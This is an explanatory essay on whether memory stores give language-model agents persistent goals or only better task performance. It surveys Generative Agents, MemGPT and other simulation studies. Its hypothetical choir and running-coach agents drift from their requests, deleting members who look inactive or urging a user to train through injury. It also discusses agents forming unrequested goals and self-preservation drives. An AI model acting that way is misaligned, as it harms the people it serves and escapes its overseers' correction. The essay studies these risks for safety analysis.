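# Does memory give language-model agents persistent goals, or only make them better at tasks?

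## Memory in a language-model agent, and what would count as a persistent goal

A language-model agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next action. Companies and researchers use such agents to repair software, navigate websites and play characters in simulations. Many agents also have a memory store, which keeps text, code or records outside the model so the program can add them to the model's input later. An agent with a memory store can resume something it began days earlier.

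That ability may mean that the agent now holds a goal over time, roughly as a person does with an unfinished job. Or it may mean only that the agent has better notes, and so does what it is asked faster and with fewer mistakes. The difference matters for AI safety because an agent that keeps pursuing a goal nobody is currently asking it to pursue needs a different kind of supervision from one that only uses its notes to do requested tasks better.

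### What the model keeps and what the harness keeps

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. Each call to the model takes in a limited amount of text, the context window, and produces more text, but nothing from the call stays in the model afterwards. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the program around it sends the transcript again with every new message. In *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute agents' loss of consistency over long tasks and repeated reasoning errors to this statelessness. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) write in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, the leading models at the time, work turn by turn in their basic chat form and keep no robust record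 of where a task stands.

Any continuity an agent has comes mostly from the harness, the program that builds the model's prompts, runs its actions and decides when to call it again. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) studies a system of four parts: the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates the work. It places memory in the harness, along with planners, retry rules and password handling. Developers regularly run into the lack of memory between runs, or episodes. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on long coding projects: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Anthropic's remedy was to have one agent set up the working environment and another do the coding.

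The harness can also change how persistent a model looks. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so the engineers added context resets to the harness. Tests of the model's "persistence" before and after that change would have given different results, even though its weights were the same.

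A memory store works as a cycle. During an episode the harness, or the model through a command that the harness offers, writes something down. The record then sits in a file or database. Later the harness searches the store for records that bear on the current situation, and it pastes what it finds into the context window next to the instructions. The model's next action may produce something new to write, and the cycle goes round again. Luo and colleagues put the reading half of this in two lines:

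mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ)

Here M is the whole store, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and mₜ is the part of the store that the search returns. The model, with its fixed weights, then assigns probabilities to possible actions given the standing instruction I, oₜ and mₜ. The harness selects an action aₜ from that distribution.

In this notation, whatever steers the next action must be in the standing instruction, the current observation, the retrieved text or the weights. A stored goal therefore has no effect at a step where the search does not return it. Retrieval can also return outdated records. Luo and colleagues point out that these can still match a search very well, so an agent may act on a goal or a fact that is no longer valid.

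### What goes into the store

The simplest kind of memory content is a record of what the agent observed and did, in order. Luo and colleagues call this stage "storage". In their next stage, "reflection", the model reviews such a record and writes a conclusion or criticism, which becomes an entry separate from the events it was based on. In the stage they call "experience", a procedure draws general rules from many similar records and keeps the rules, which take up far less space than the records. Memory stores can also hold facts (such as where a certain report belongs), skills written as working programs, and plans.

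Unlike a fact or a skill, which is useful for many aims, a plan usually names one. A store that holds only events, facts and skills could therefore make an agent much more capable without containing any statement of what the agent should be doing. In practice the categories overlap, since a conclusion such as "the address list still needs work" is already partly a plan.

Zhu and Cai criticize the habit of calling an agent "persistent" without saying what persists. They propose reporting persistence "object by object" and distinguish six objects. The right-hand column below applies their list to an invented agent that helps the secretary of an amateur choir.

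| What persists | What it means | The choir's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The state of a conversation carries over from turn to turn | This morning's messages are still in context |
| Task | Work can pause, resume or continue in the background | A half-checked address list can be taken up again |
| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections last from one encounter to the next | A record shows that the treasurer was away last week |
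| Skills | Procedures from earlier tasks remain available to run | A script for correcting postcodes is on file |
| Environment | The world stays changed, or goes on changing, out of the agent's view | The shared spreadsheet is still half corrected |
| Authority | Credentials or permissions outlast the original request | The agent's login to the choir's mailbox still works |

None of the six is a goal. Task persistence is the closest, but a resumable task can sit in a database for a year without anything resuming it. Elsewhere, Zhu and Cai include objectives among the things a reviewer should ask about when checking what survives an interruption. They regard durable permission, the last row of the table, as a different kind of risk from durable memory, because an agent with a standing login can act on live systems after the rules or the people concerned have changed. They also judge the public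 evidence, up to August 2026, to be much stronger for agents completing bounded episodes than for agents managing obligations over weeks or months.

### One unfinished note, four outcomes

Suppose the choir secretary asked the agent last week to check 120 members' addresses. It checked forty and, before the episode ended, saved a to-do note in its store, recording that forty were done, eighty remained, and the postcodes in the old file were unreliable. Today a new episode begins and the harness puts the note into the context window. The agent could then do several quite different things.

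If the secretary asks for the address check again, the note lets the agent start at number forty-one, ignore the old postcodes and finish much faster. This is a **competence gain**, meaning that the agent completes a task set by someone else better or faster. The aim came from today's request, so the agent would have had it without the note.

Or the secretary might say nothing about addresses and ask for a newsletter. The agent writes the newsletter and then goes back to the addresses. The old file has disappeared in the meantime, so it asks for the membership forms and works from those. That would be **goal persistence**: continued pursuit of one goal across interruptions, distractions or episodes, with the means adjusted when circumstances change. The goal is still the secretary's. The adjustment matters, because an agent that kept trying to open the missing file would be replaying a record,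 and its claim to be pursuing anything would be weaker. (Formal accounts of intention, which are older than language models, make a comparable demand.)

**Goal drift** is a gradual or sudden move away from the goal that someone gave the agent. Suppose an agent rewrites its note at the end of every episode, making it a little shorter each time. "Check the addresses" becomes "tidy the membership list", and by the fourth week the agent is deleting singers who look inactive. The memory caused this drift, since an agent without the note would have had only the secretary's own words to follow. Luo and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which an explicit high-level goal stored in memory can keep an agent on its overall objective when each step looks sensible only locally. Both effects seem possible, and which one dominates probably depends on whether the harness preserves the original wording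 or lets the model paraphrase it.

Finally, the note might contain an item that nobody requested, such as a map of where all the singers live, and the agent might spend today's episode drawing it. If the agent chose that aim itself, this is a **self-directed project**, a multi-step undertaking whose aim no prompt stated. This is hard to establish because today's prompt does state the aim, since the harness pasted the note into it. An investigator would have to find the episode in which the words first appeared and read that episode's prompt too. A line there such as "suggest improvements to the choir's records" would be enough to undermine the claim that the agent chose the aim itself.

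These outcomes can occur together, and they can look the same from outside. If a log shows the agent reading its note and then checking eighty addresses, a reader can't tell whether this is a competence gain or goal persistence without knowing what the secretary asked for that morning. Even that may not be enough. If the standing instruction tells the agent to finish whatever is on its list, the agent will reliably return to old work because someone wrote that instruction. The combined system then does pursue a goal across episodes, but the memory has supplied only the list.

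### Continuity as a mark of agency, or as a component of a service

Writers on AI safety disagree about how much continuity over time matters. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, tie it closely to agency. They describe agency as depending on the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness, each of which is a matter of degree. To have a goal, on their account, is to prefer one outcome to another when the facts don't determine which to prefer. Because that choice is arbitrary, "goal-directedness requires a persistent state to keep track of that choice." They add that such a state gives a system awareness of its own situation and may contain hidden goals that conflict with what people want.

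Their proposed alternative, called Scientist AI, follows from this. It would answer questions about the world with probabilities and keep no memory between questions, so that identical queries would get the same answer. They also explain that this safeguard could be undone by feeding the system's own outputs, together with new observations, back into its next query, which is roughly what an agent's harness does.

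The argument shows that a goal has to be held somewhere, but not that it has to be held in a memory store. One of Bengio and colleagues' examples of goal-directedness is a chess program, which needs no record of earlier games to prefer winning to losing. They also observe that a language model without any goal-directed training can act in a goal-directed way if the harness writes the goal into the prompt at each step. So an agent can have a goal without a memory store, and the argument doesn't rule out an agent that has a memory store but no goal. Adding a memory store makes a lasting goal easier to have, but may not by itself give the agent one.

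Seth Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that agents with memory will accumulate beliefs, and that a few of those beliefs will change what their existing goals mean in practice. For example, an agent that values being helpful and honest to people might conclude that some AIs count as people, and store that conclusion. The agent would then apply its goal very differently, although no one had edited it. Herd grants that most learning only helps a system pursue the goals it already has, and calls the early signs of such shifts in chatbots noisy. On this view, the learning that changes goals is hard to separate from the learning that makes an agent useful.

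K. Eric Drexler makes the fullest case for the contrary position. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he treats advanced AI as a growing collection of services, in which agents are "a class of service-providing products" and have no special role in driving progress. A service, according to a 2018 talk on the Effective Altruism website, does something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Drexler's report also argues that learning and competence are separable, and that human-like abilities do not imply human-like goals.

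In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Drexler accepts that complex work will reward persistent models of the world, accumulated skills and understanding that carries over between contexts. He argues that none of this requires a continuing "self" with drives to preserve itself, and that such a self would not help with the tasks. For example, if a fleet of deployed systems all receive updates drawn from the whole fleet's experience, knowledge persists even though no individual system does. Drexler calls the default behaviour of current systems "responsive agency", meaning that they apply intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role.

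This argument is persuasive about self-preservation, Drexler's main concern. It applies less to goal persistence in the plain sense, since the choir's agent could return to its addresses for months without any drive to keep itself running. Drexler claims only that some designs for highly capable AI stay bounded and steerable. He accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and mentions systems deliberately designed to maintain a goal as one way this can happen.

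The two camps are therefore closer than their vocabulary makes them seem. Both can accept that a memory store can be merely a convenience, and that a designer can build an agent that keeps a goal. They still disagree about how often information stored for one task ends up determining the agent's next task without anyone having arranged it. This is an empirical question, but both sides rely mainly on conceptual arguments. Herd noted in 2025 that researchers could already test the question with simple agents in text-based worlds.

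### Three questions for any case

**Who supplied the goal?** Under Luo and colleagues' formula, the goal could have come from the standing instruction, the current observation, the retrieved text or the weights. A goal found in retrieved text also has to be traced to whoever wrote that text. A user may have written it, or the agent in an earlier episode, or a researcher who filled the memory store before the run began, as with the Valentine's Day party in the simulated town of Generative Agents.

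The usual way to test whether memory gives an agent a goal or only makes it more capable is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. If the agent pursues the same aim without its memory, only more slowly, the memory was helping it do the task. If it stops, the memory may have held the goal, but the agent may also have stopped because it lost facts and skills it needed. Deleting only the lines that state the aim would be more informative. Few conclusions about goals are safe without some comparison of this sort.

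A more competent agent completes more tasks and works faster, whether or not it keeps a goal over time. Even measures that sound like endurance can measure skill. Kwa and colleagues' "time horizon", for instance, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% success. Zhu and Cai stress that this reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can safely be left unattended. To detect a persistent goal, a study needs a situation where the old aim and the current request call for different actions, as they did when the secretary asked for a newsletter. It also has to record which one the agent served and whether the agent later came back to the other.

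## Generative Agents: plans and a party in a simulated town

The best-known example of language-model agents that seem to follow something through over more than one day is a simulated town. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents into Smallville, a game world in the style of *The Sims*, and ran it for two game days. Each agent had its own memory store, and gpt-3.5-turbo wrote all of their plans and dialogue. That model is now several generations old, so the numbers from the original run are mainly of historical interest, but researchers were still running versions of the memory design in 2025.

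### The memory stream and the retrieval score

The researchers wrote a paragraph about each character, and the harness stored each phrase of it as a separate memory. Some of those phrases already contained aims. For example, John Lin, who runs the pharmacy, starts the simulation with a memory that he is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication.

From then on the harness adds everything the agent perceives, including its own actions, to a list called the memory stream. Each record holds a plain-English sentence and the times when the harness added it and last retrieved it. The list soon outgrows the context window, so the harness scores every record against the current situation and passes only the highest-scoring ones to the model.

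The score has three parts. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the record. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the record enters the stream. For example, brushing teeth rates 1 and a break-up rates 10. The harness calculates relevance by converting the record and the current situation into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measuring how closely their directions match. It then rescales each part so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds the three.

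Suppose Isabella Rodriguez, who runs Hobbs Cafe, sees her friend Maria come in, and her memory stream holds just three records. The bracketed raw values below are invented.

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party | 0.95 (2 hours) | 1.00 (8) | 0.67 (0.60) | 2.62 |
| Maria was studying for a chemistry test | 0.00 (24 hours) | 0.17 (3) | 1.00 (0.80) | 1.17 |
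| The refrigerator is empty | 1.00 (1 hour) | 0.00 (2) | 0.00 (0.20) | 1.00 |

The party's recency, for example, starts as 0.995² = 0.990. Values in the column range from 0.995²⁴ = 0.887 to 0.995, so it rescales to (0.990 − 0.887) / (0.995 − 0.887), or about 0.95. The party ranks first by a wide margin, and Maria probably gets an invitation.

If the harness had not retrieved the party record for 48 hours, the record's recency would fall to 0 and the chemistry test's would rise to 0.48. The party would still come first, but only by 1.67 to 1.65. Before rescaling, recency decays slowly. It takes nearly six days to halve, and in a two-day run it can't fall below about 0.79. Rescaling increases its effect by stretching whatever differences exist over the whole range from 0 to 1.

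Each retrieval resets the clock, so a goal that keeps coming up stays prominent, which makes it more likely to come up again. LangChain, a popular programming library, offers the same feature in its *Time-Weighted Retriever*. According to its documentation, frequently accessed records stay "fresh" and score higher. The formula isn't specific to goals, so an empty refrigerator that Isabella passed every hour would stay prominent too.

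Goals can also enter the prompt through a short self-description. At regular intervals, the harness searches the stream for the character's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress, and the model condenses the results into a paragraph. The harness then includes this paragraph in many of the character's prompts. It works much like a standing instruction, except that its text comes from the character's memories and changes as they do. A goal included in the self-description therefore appears in the prompt at most steps, whatever its retrieval score.

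### Reflections and day plans

Agents judged poorly from raw observations alone. When asked to choose someone to spend an hour with, the student Klaus Mueller picked Wolfgang, whom he constantly passed in the dormitory but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added reflections. The harness starts a reflection when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It shows the model the latest 100 records and asks for the three most salient questions those records could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for insights, with the numbers of the records that support them. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

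Reflections go back into the stream and can serve as evidence for further reflections, forming a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly general statements above them. A goal could plausibly form here without anyone writing it down, because a series of similar actions can lead to a general statement of what the character cares about, which can then shape later plans. Klaus's case doesn't show this, since the statement only described work he was already doing.

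Agents also need plans, because a model that chose each action separately would send Klaus to lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. Each morning, the harness prompts the model with the self-description and a summary of the previous day to write a plan of five to eight items. The model then splits these into hour-long blocks and the blocks into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, working out the detail only for the near future. Every entry has a place, a start time and a duration, and the harness stores the plans in the memory stream with everything else.

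At each time step, the harness also gives the model the agent's new observations, and the model outputs whether the agent should continue its plan or react. If the agent reacts, the harness regenerates the plan from that moment. When a user set Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and remade her breakfast. This is a modest example of changing a plan while keeping its goal. But each plan covers only one day, so a goal lasts longer only if the self-description, the summary of the previous day or a retrieved memory carries it into the next morning's plan.

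### What the believability ranking measured

Park and colleagues tested the architecture with an ablation that measured how believable the agents' answers were in interviews. This is narrower than testing whether memory makes agents behave coherently over time, though people sometimes cite the ablation as evidence of that. After the two days, the researchers asked the agents about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises and their views of other people. Several versions of the same agent answered each question, some without access to parts of the memory stream, and so did a crowdworker who had watched a replay of the agent's life. One hundred evaluators ranked the answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games.

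| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No memory stream | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two, so there is good evidence that memory, plans and reflections make answers more believable. Some of the gain comes from the agents knowing more. Without reflections, Maria said she couldn't suggest a birthday present for Wolfgang because she didn't know what he liked, but with them she proposed books on music composition.

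All the versions, however, drew on one shared history, in which the agent had lived through both days with the full architecture. The researchers removed access to memory only for the interview. They explain that separate runs would have diverged and been hard to compare, and they expect their method to understate the real differences. The method is reasonable for measuring believability, but it is less useful for studying goals. No agent went through 13 and 14 February without its memory, so the study can't show whether Isabella would have dropped the party or held it with worse invitations.

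The questions about plans have a similar limit. A sensible answer to "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" shows that an agent can report a plan, not that it will keep to it. In one interview, Tom Moreno was sure that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at the Valentine's party, but unsure whether there was a party. The search had retrieved what he intended to do at the party but not the fact that it was happening.

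### Where the party came from

The idea for the party came from Park and colleagues, who wrote into Isabella's starting memory that she intended to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. They also gave Maria a crush on Klaus. The agents produced the rest. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them, spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating, and got Maria to help. Maria then asked Klaus to come with her.

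By the end, 12 agents besides Isabella had heard about the party, and five of them came. The researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three cited conflicts, including Rajiv, a painter who was busy preparing a show. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to attend. A character in this architecture mostly follows its day plan, so remembering an invitation doesn't change what it does unless the invitation enters the plan. Rajiv's absence may be better evidence of a lasting aim than the guests' attendance, since he kept to his own project when invited to the party. The researchers don't trace where that project came from.

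News that Sam Moore was running for mayor spread in a similar way. The researchers put the candidacy in Sam's starting memory, and two days later eight of the 25 agents knew about it. When an agent said it knew about the party or the election, the researchers confirmed this by finding the conversation in which it had heard the news. Users could also give an agent a goal during the run by speaking as its "inner voice". When a user told John Lin in this way that he was going to run against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

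In each of these cases, the researchers or a user supplied the goal, and the agents added the subsidiary steps. Isabella kept her aim through two days of serving coffee and a night's sleep, and she found suitable ways to pursue it. That meets part of the definition of goal persistence. But nothing obstructed the party, and nobody gave Isabella a competing task, so the original run didn't test how firmly she held the goal. In a footnote, *Generative Agents* compares its agents to animated Disney characters and cautions that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency".

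The attendance figures are even weaker evidence of goals than they seem. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) asked DeepSeek, a newer model, to decide whether to pass on the news and whether to attend. Itkin fitted two simple probability rules to the answers and ran them on an acquaintance network of 25 agents. On average, 11.4 agents heard of the party and 4.5 attended, close to Smallville's 13 (counting Isabella) and 5. The match depends on the assumed network, because Itkin did not have the town's actual network. Roughly 7 agents heard when each had about four acquaintances, and roughly 19 when each had ten. Even so, a model in which nobody plans anything can produce similar totals, so any evidence of a goal has to come from what Isabella did from one day to the next.

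### Isabella's changing interests

Isabella's memory also seems to have changed her interests. Other agents kept suggesting ideas for the party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These didn't fit her character, but she rarely said no. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was "very interested in literature" and was exploring ways to promote creativity in the community.

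Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model helpful and agreeable, made the agents too cooperative. Memory could plausibly add to this effect. When an agent politely agrees to something, the agreement is stored, later searches retrieve it, and it can then become part of the agent's self-description. This is an inference from the design, since nobody ran a version of Isabella without memory for comparison. Her case may be mild goal drift, because her interests broadened but the party still went ahead.

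Something similar happened in Kaiya, Naim and colleagues' *Lyfe Agents* (2023), another small simulation, in which the designers gave two agents the goal of starting clubs. In interviews before the run, many agents firmly preferred a particular club. By the end, many of them were less firm, but the club leaders stayed loyal to their own clubs. Perhaps agents are harder for others to sway from an explicitly assigned goal than from a preference in their character description, but two leaders are too few to settle it.

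### Rerunning the party with flu in the news

Psychologists ran a better test of Isabella's goal while studying how fear of infection affects social life. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the town with GPT-4.1-mini. They ran 13 February three times and split each run in two that night. In one branch the agents read a newspaper article about a swine flu epidemic before bed, and in the other they read nothing.

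In the three runs without the flu article, 8, 6 and 8 guests came to the party, somewhat more than in 2023. With the article, Isabella held the party in one run, with one guest, and postponed it in the other two. In the third run she spent the day telling her regular customers about the postponement in person. Five minutes before the planned start, an average of about 11 agents knew of the party in the runs with the article and about 13 in the runs without it, so a lack of awareness explains little of the drop in attendance. In one extra run with an article about diabetes, which isn't infectious, 7 guests came, and Isabella planned to use the party to raise awareness of the disease.

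This is more informative than the original party, because the plan changed sensibly when circumstances did. An agent that was only replaying a stored intention would have put up the decorations anyway. But much of this behaviour came from the harness. Each night it carried the party forward by giving the model the character's previous status and notes for the next day. It then prompted the model for an updated status and allowed it to "add, remove, or adjust scheduled activities". The flu prompt also included a question about how the news might affect the character's social interactions and a statement that some neighbours had seemed unwell, which together came close to an instruction to reconsider the party.

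It is also unclear whether Isabella still had the goal afterwards. She said the party was postponed, and one customer asked her to let him know the new date. Her plan for the 14th in that run includes no step towards finding a new date, and the simulation ended that day. A third day would have helped to show whether she had put the goal on hold or lost it.

Choi and colleagues report that the model often made errors before they forced it to answer in a fixed format. After an error, the program fell back on hard-coded actions such as visiting the park. This makes it even harder to infer motives from this kind of simulation, because a visit that looks like a character's choice may be the program's response to an error.

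### Roles and projects in larger societies

In the larger simulations that followed, agents came closer to having aims that nobody assigned them. The most ambitious, *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), from the company Altera, placed agents in the game Minecraft in groups of up to about a thousand. The agents used GPT-4o and had separate modules for memory, goal generation, social awareness and other functions, which all ran in parallel.

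In one experiment, 30 agents began with the same personality, remembered locations and community goal of surviving and building an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent generated its own goal, and GPT-4o later inferred the agent's role from sets of five consecutive goals. The agents took on roles such as farmer, miner, engineer and guard, and mostly kept them over the 20-minute run. Their behaviour matched their roles; for example, farmers gathered seeds and guards built fences. When the researchers removed the social awareness module, the agents took on similar roles and did not keep them.

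No one told a particular agent to be a farmer, so the division of labour is a finding about unassigned roles. The persistence of those roles is weaker evidence of persistent goals, because agents were instructed to keep their subgoals. The prompt used to generate each new goal contained the community goal, the agent's current subgoal and the instruction "Keep the same subgoal unless you don't have one", or unless the agent had already achieved it. The roles also followed the assigned goal closely. A village told to build a military society produced scouts and strategists, and one told to be artistic produced curators and collectors.

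In a single run with 500 agents, the parody religion Pastafarianism kept spreading for more than two hours. The researchers had described each of its 20 priests as determined to convert as many people as possible, so the priests' persistence was part of their assigned character. They counted an agent as converted when it used words such as "Pastafarian", so a convert may only have picked up some vocabulary.

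The same run produced a better candidate for self-directed projects. Apart from the priests, the agents had randomly generated personalities, and their goals came to include pranks, dance parties, meditation circles and environmental schemes. Different towns favoured different themes, which rose and fell in popularity. The analysis counted themes across whole towns, so it doesn't show whether any one agent chose a project and kept to it. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents "lack robust innate drives" such as survival and curiosity. They also describe how a false record can end a goal early. An agent asked what it is eating may invent the answer "a bagel", later read that answer back and conclude that it no longer needs to look for food.

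Later work has studied longer histories and larger populations. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) put pairs of role-playing agents through 40 consecutive conversations, with a new goal assigned for each. When the agents had full transcripts of all their earlier conversations, every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, became less believable and worse at achieving its goals as the series went on. Summaries of 200 to 300 words per conversation improved both. With too much history, the models sometimes confused the current conversation with an earlier one, so an agent that mentions an earlier goal is not necessarily still pursuing it. Because each conversation came with its own goal, the study measures how memory affects competence.

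Researchers have also studied agents outside controlled simulations, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts about 185,000 active agents and more than 4 million posts in the site's first eight months. It is hard to say who supplied the goals there, because the number of autonomous accounts is disputed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that influence on the site was short-lived and that no stable structure or consensus formed, and attributes this to the absence of a shared social memory. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents there drift away from their assigned roles.

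Missing memory is a plausible explanation, but it rests on observations of a site that never had a shared memory. None of these studies removed memory from language-model agents partway through a run to see what happened to their goals. In *Project Sid*, even the stripped-down baseline agents kept their memory module. Itkin's work on AgentSociety, a simulation of more than 10,000 language-model agents, comes closest to such a test. Itkin used a simplified mathematical copy of the society, in which no language model was running, and deleted the agents' memory of their own convictions. Most of the polarisation between groups disappeared. That outcome was a pattern of opinion across the population, and there were no individual goals to lose.

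## MemGPT: an agent that manages its own memory

In Smallville, the harness stored everything an agent perceived, and a formula chose which records to retrieve. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) let the model make most of those decisions. The idea came from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger than it is by moving data between fast memory and disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory. The model moves text in and out of it by calling functions, which are commands the harness carries out.

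### One overflow, step by step

The prompt has three parts. The system instructions, which the model can't change, explain how the memory works and which functions the model can call. The working context is a fixed-size block of text where the model keeps important facts about the user and its own persona. The third part is a queue of recent messages that starts with a summary of older ones.

Suppose a user, Alice, mentions early in a long chat that she is training for a half marathon and would like the agent to ask about it now and then. The version of GPT-4 that Packer and colleagues used had a context window of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). They estimate about 1,000 tokens for the instructions and 50 for each message, so the window is 70% full after about 95 messages. Around then, the harness adds a warning to the queue that messages will soon be removed. The model can then copy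 what matters into the working context or into archival storage, a searchable database outside the context window.

The window is full after about 144 messages. The harness then removes roughly the oldest 80, enough to free half the window, and generates a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay indefinitely in a second database, called recall storage, which the model can also search.

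What happens to Alice's request depends on where it is stored. If the model copied it into the working context, it appears in every later prompt. If it is only in the summary, it can be lost each time the context overflows and the summary is rewritten, like items in the choir agent's shrinking to-do note. If it is only in a database, the model has to search for it, and little would trigger that search when the prompt contains no trace of the request.

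### What makes the model run again

By default, a MemGPT agent stops after a function call and waits. When it needs another step, it adds a flag to the call, and the harness runs the model again as soon as the function finishes. This lets the agent look through several pages of search results before it replies. According to *Heartbeats (legacy)*, a documentation page from Letta, the company that grew out of MemGPT, the harness also runs the model again whenever a call fails. The agent's apparent determination after an error is therefore partly due to this rule in the harness.

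Without the flag, the model doesn't run until an event arrives. Usually a user triggers the event by sending a message or uploading a document, but a timer can also trigger it. Packer and colleagues write that timed events allow MemGPT to run "unprompted", putting the word in quotation marks themselves. The harness converts the timed event into a text message and adds it to the prompt, so the model still responds to a message, though no person sent it.

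A timer can prompt the agent to act, which memory can't do. If Alice didn't write and no timer fired, the half marathon could stay in the working context for a year and the agent would never ask about it. A timer can also produce persistent behaviour without a memory store. A program that calls a model every hour with the instruction to check a server's disks will keep checking them indefinitely. In that case, the goal is in the schedule and belongs to whoever wrote it.

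### What the 2023 tests measured

The best-known results concern recall of earlier conversations. Packer and colleagues tested this with chats in which pairs of people kept up assigned personas over five sessions. One language model wrote questions that only someone who remembered the chats could answer, such as where the two people had lunch after surfing, and another graded the answers.

| Model | With a summary of the chats | With MemGPT |
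|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

These are large gains, but the comparison favoured MemGPT. It could search the full text of the chats, while the other models had only an incomplete summary. Five sessions of about a dozen messages come to roughly 3,000 tokens by the estimate above, so the whole record would have fitted into GPT-4's window. Packer and colleagues also told MemGPT to give its best guess, but told the comparison models to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information.

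The researchers also had MemGPT write the opening message of a new conversation, and scored the message by its similarity to the facts in the persona descriptions. With GPT-4, MemGPT scored 0.868, against 0.800 for openers written by people, perhaps because its openers were longer and covered more of the facts. The test required MemGPT to start the conversation, so the result doesn't show initiative.

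In a test with 50 questions about Wikipedia articles, MemGPT could keep fetching results, so its accuracy did not depend on how many documents fitted into the window. But it often stopped before it had seen all the results. The last test used 140 pairs of random codes, in which looking up one code might return another that the agent had to look up in turn. GPT-4 alone scored 0% once there were three of these extra steps, while GPT-4 with MemGPT could handle four, the most the test included. With the same harness, GPT-4 Turbo's scores began to fall at two extra steps because it made too few lookups. This test came closest to measuring persistence, but the researchers had instructed the agent, in capital letters, not to stop searching until it had verified that the chain was finished.

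All four tests measured how well the agent performed tasks that the researchers set. None gave the agent a goal to keep from one session to the next, or a chance to form one.

### Rewriting the persona and the objectives

Packer and colleagues therefore did not test the feature that matters most for persistent goals, which is the model's ability to edit its own prompt. They write that it can do so to reflect "its evolving understanding of its current objectives and responsibilities". Like the self-descriptions in Smallville, the working context acts much like a standing instruction, but in MemGPT the model decides when to change it.

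The agent can use the same functions to make very different edits. If Alice's race moves from May to September and the agent corrects the date, it is only choosing what to remember. If it writes "ask Alice about her training every week", it is recording how it understood her request. But it might write "get Alice to take running seriously", and a month later urge her to train through an injury. That would be a choice about what to pursue, or at least goal drift, since Alice asked only for an occasional question. The harness processes all three edits the same way, so to tell them apart we would have to trace each one to its origin, as with the choir agent's map.

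Later experiments give some idea of how agents use this freedom. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in a simulated world with little water. Each agent had a fixed original profile and an editable copy, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. In runs of 40 time steps, five of the 25 agents changed the copy when the harness often prompted them to reflect, and only one did when it seldom prompted them. Many agents died during these runs, which limited their opportunities to edit their profiles. In longer runs, the new boundaries most often concerned self-deception, for example "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues analysed changes to boundaries, not to goals, and they caution that an edited profile doesn't show that the agent has a lasting value or acts differently.

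Fixed instructions don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini tasks such as releasing a security patch with incomplete data, and a judge model rated its decisiveness. With a self-description that stressed caution, the agent scored 2.0. With one that stressed quick decisions, plus memories of users who wanted speed and confidence, it scored 7.0. When Tallam restored the cautious description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained (3.4 of 5.0 points).

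The experiment was small and tested a style of decision rather than a goal. Tallam also didn't test an agent that had the cautious description from the start and met the same users. The users' stored preferences alone might explain the result, if the agent was just doing what it remembered them wanting. Either way, developers can't assume that locking or restoring the top of the prompt will determine how the agent behaves.

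### From working context to editable system prompts

MemGPT's successor, Letta, has made more of the prompt editable. According to Letta's *Memory*, an agent's memory is now a folder of text files with a full version history. The harness loads everything in one subfolder into the system prompt, and the agent can write files, edit them and move them in or out of that subfolder. Background "dream" agents can review recent conversations and add lessons to the files.

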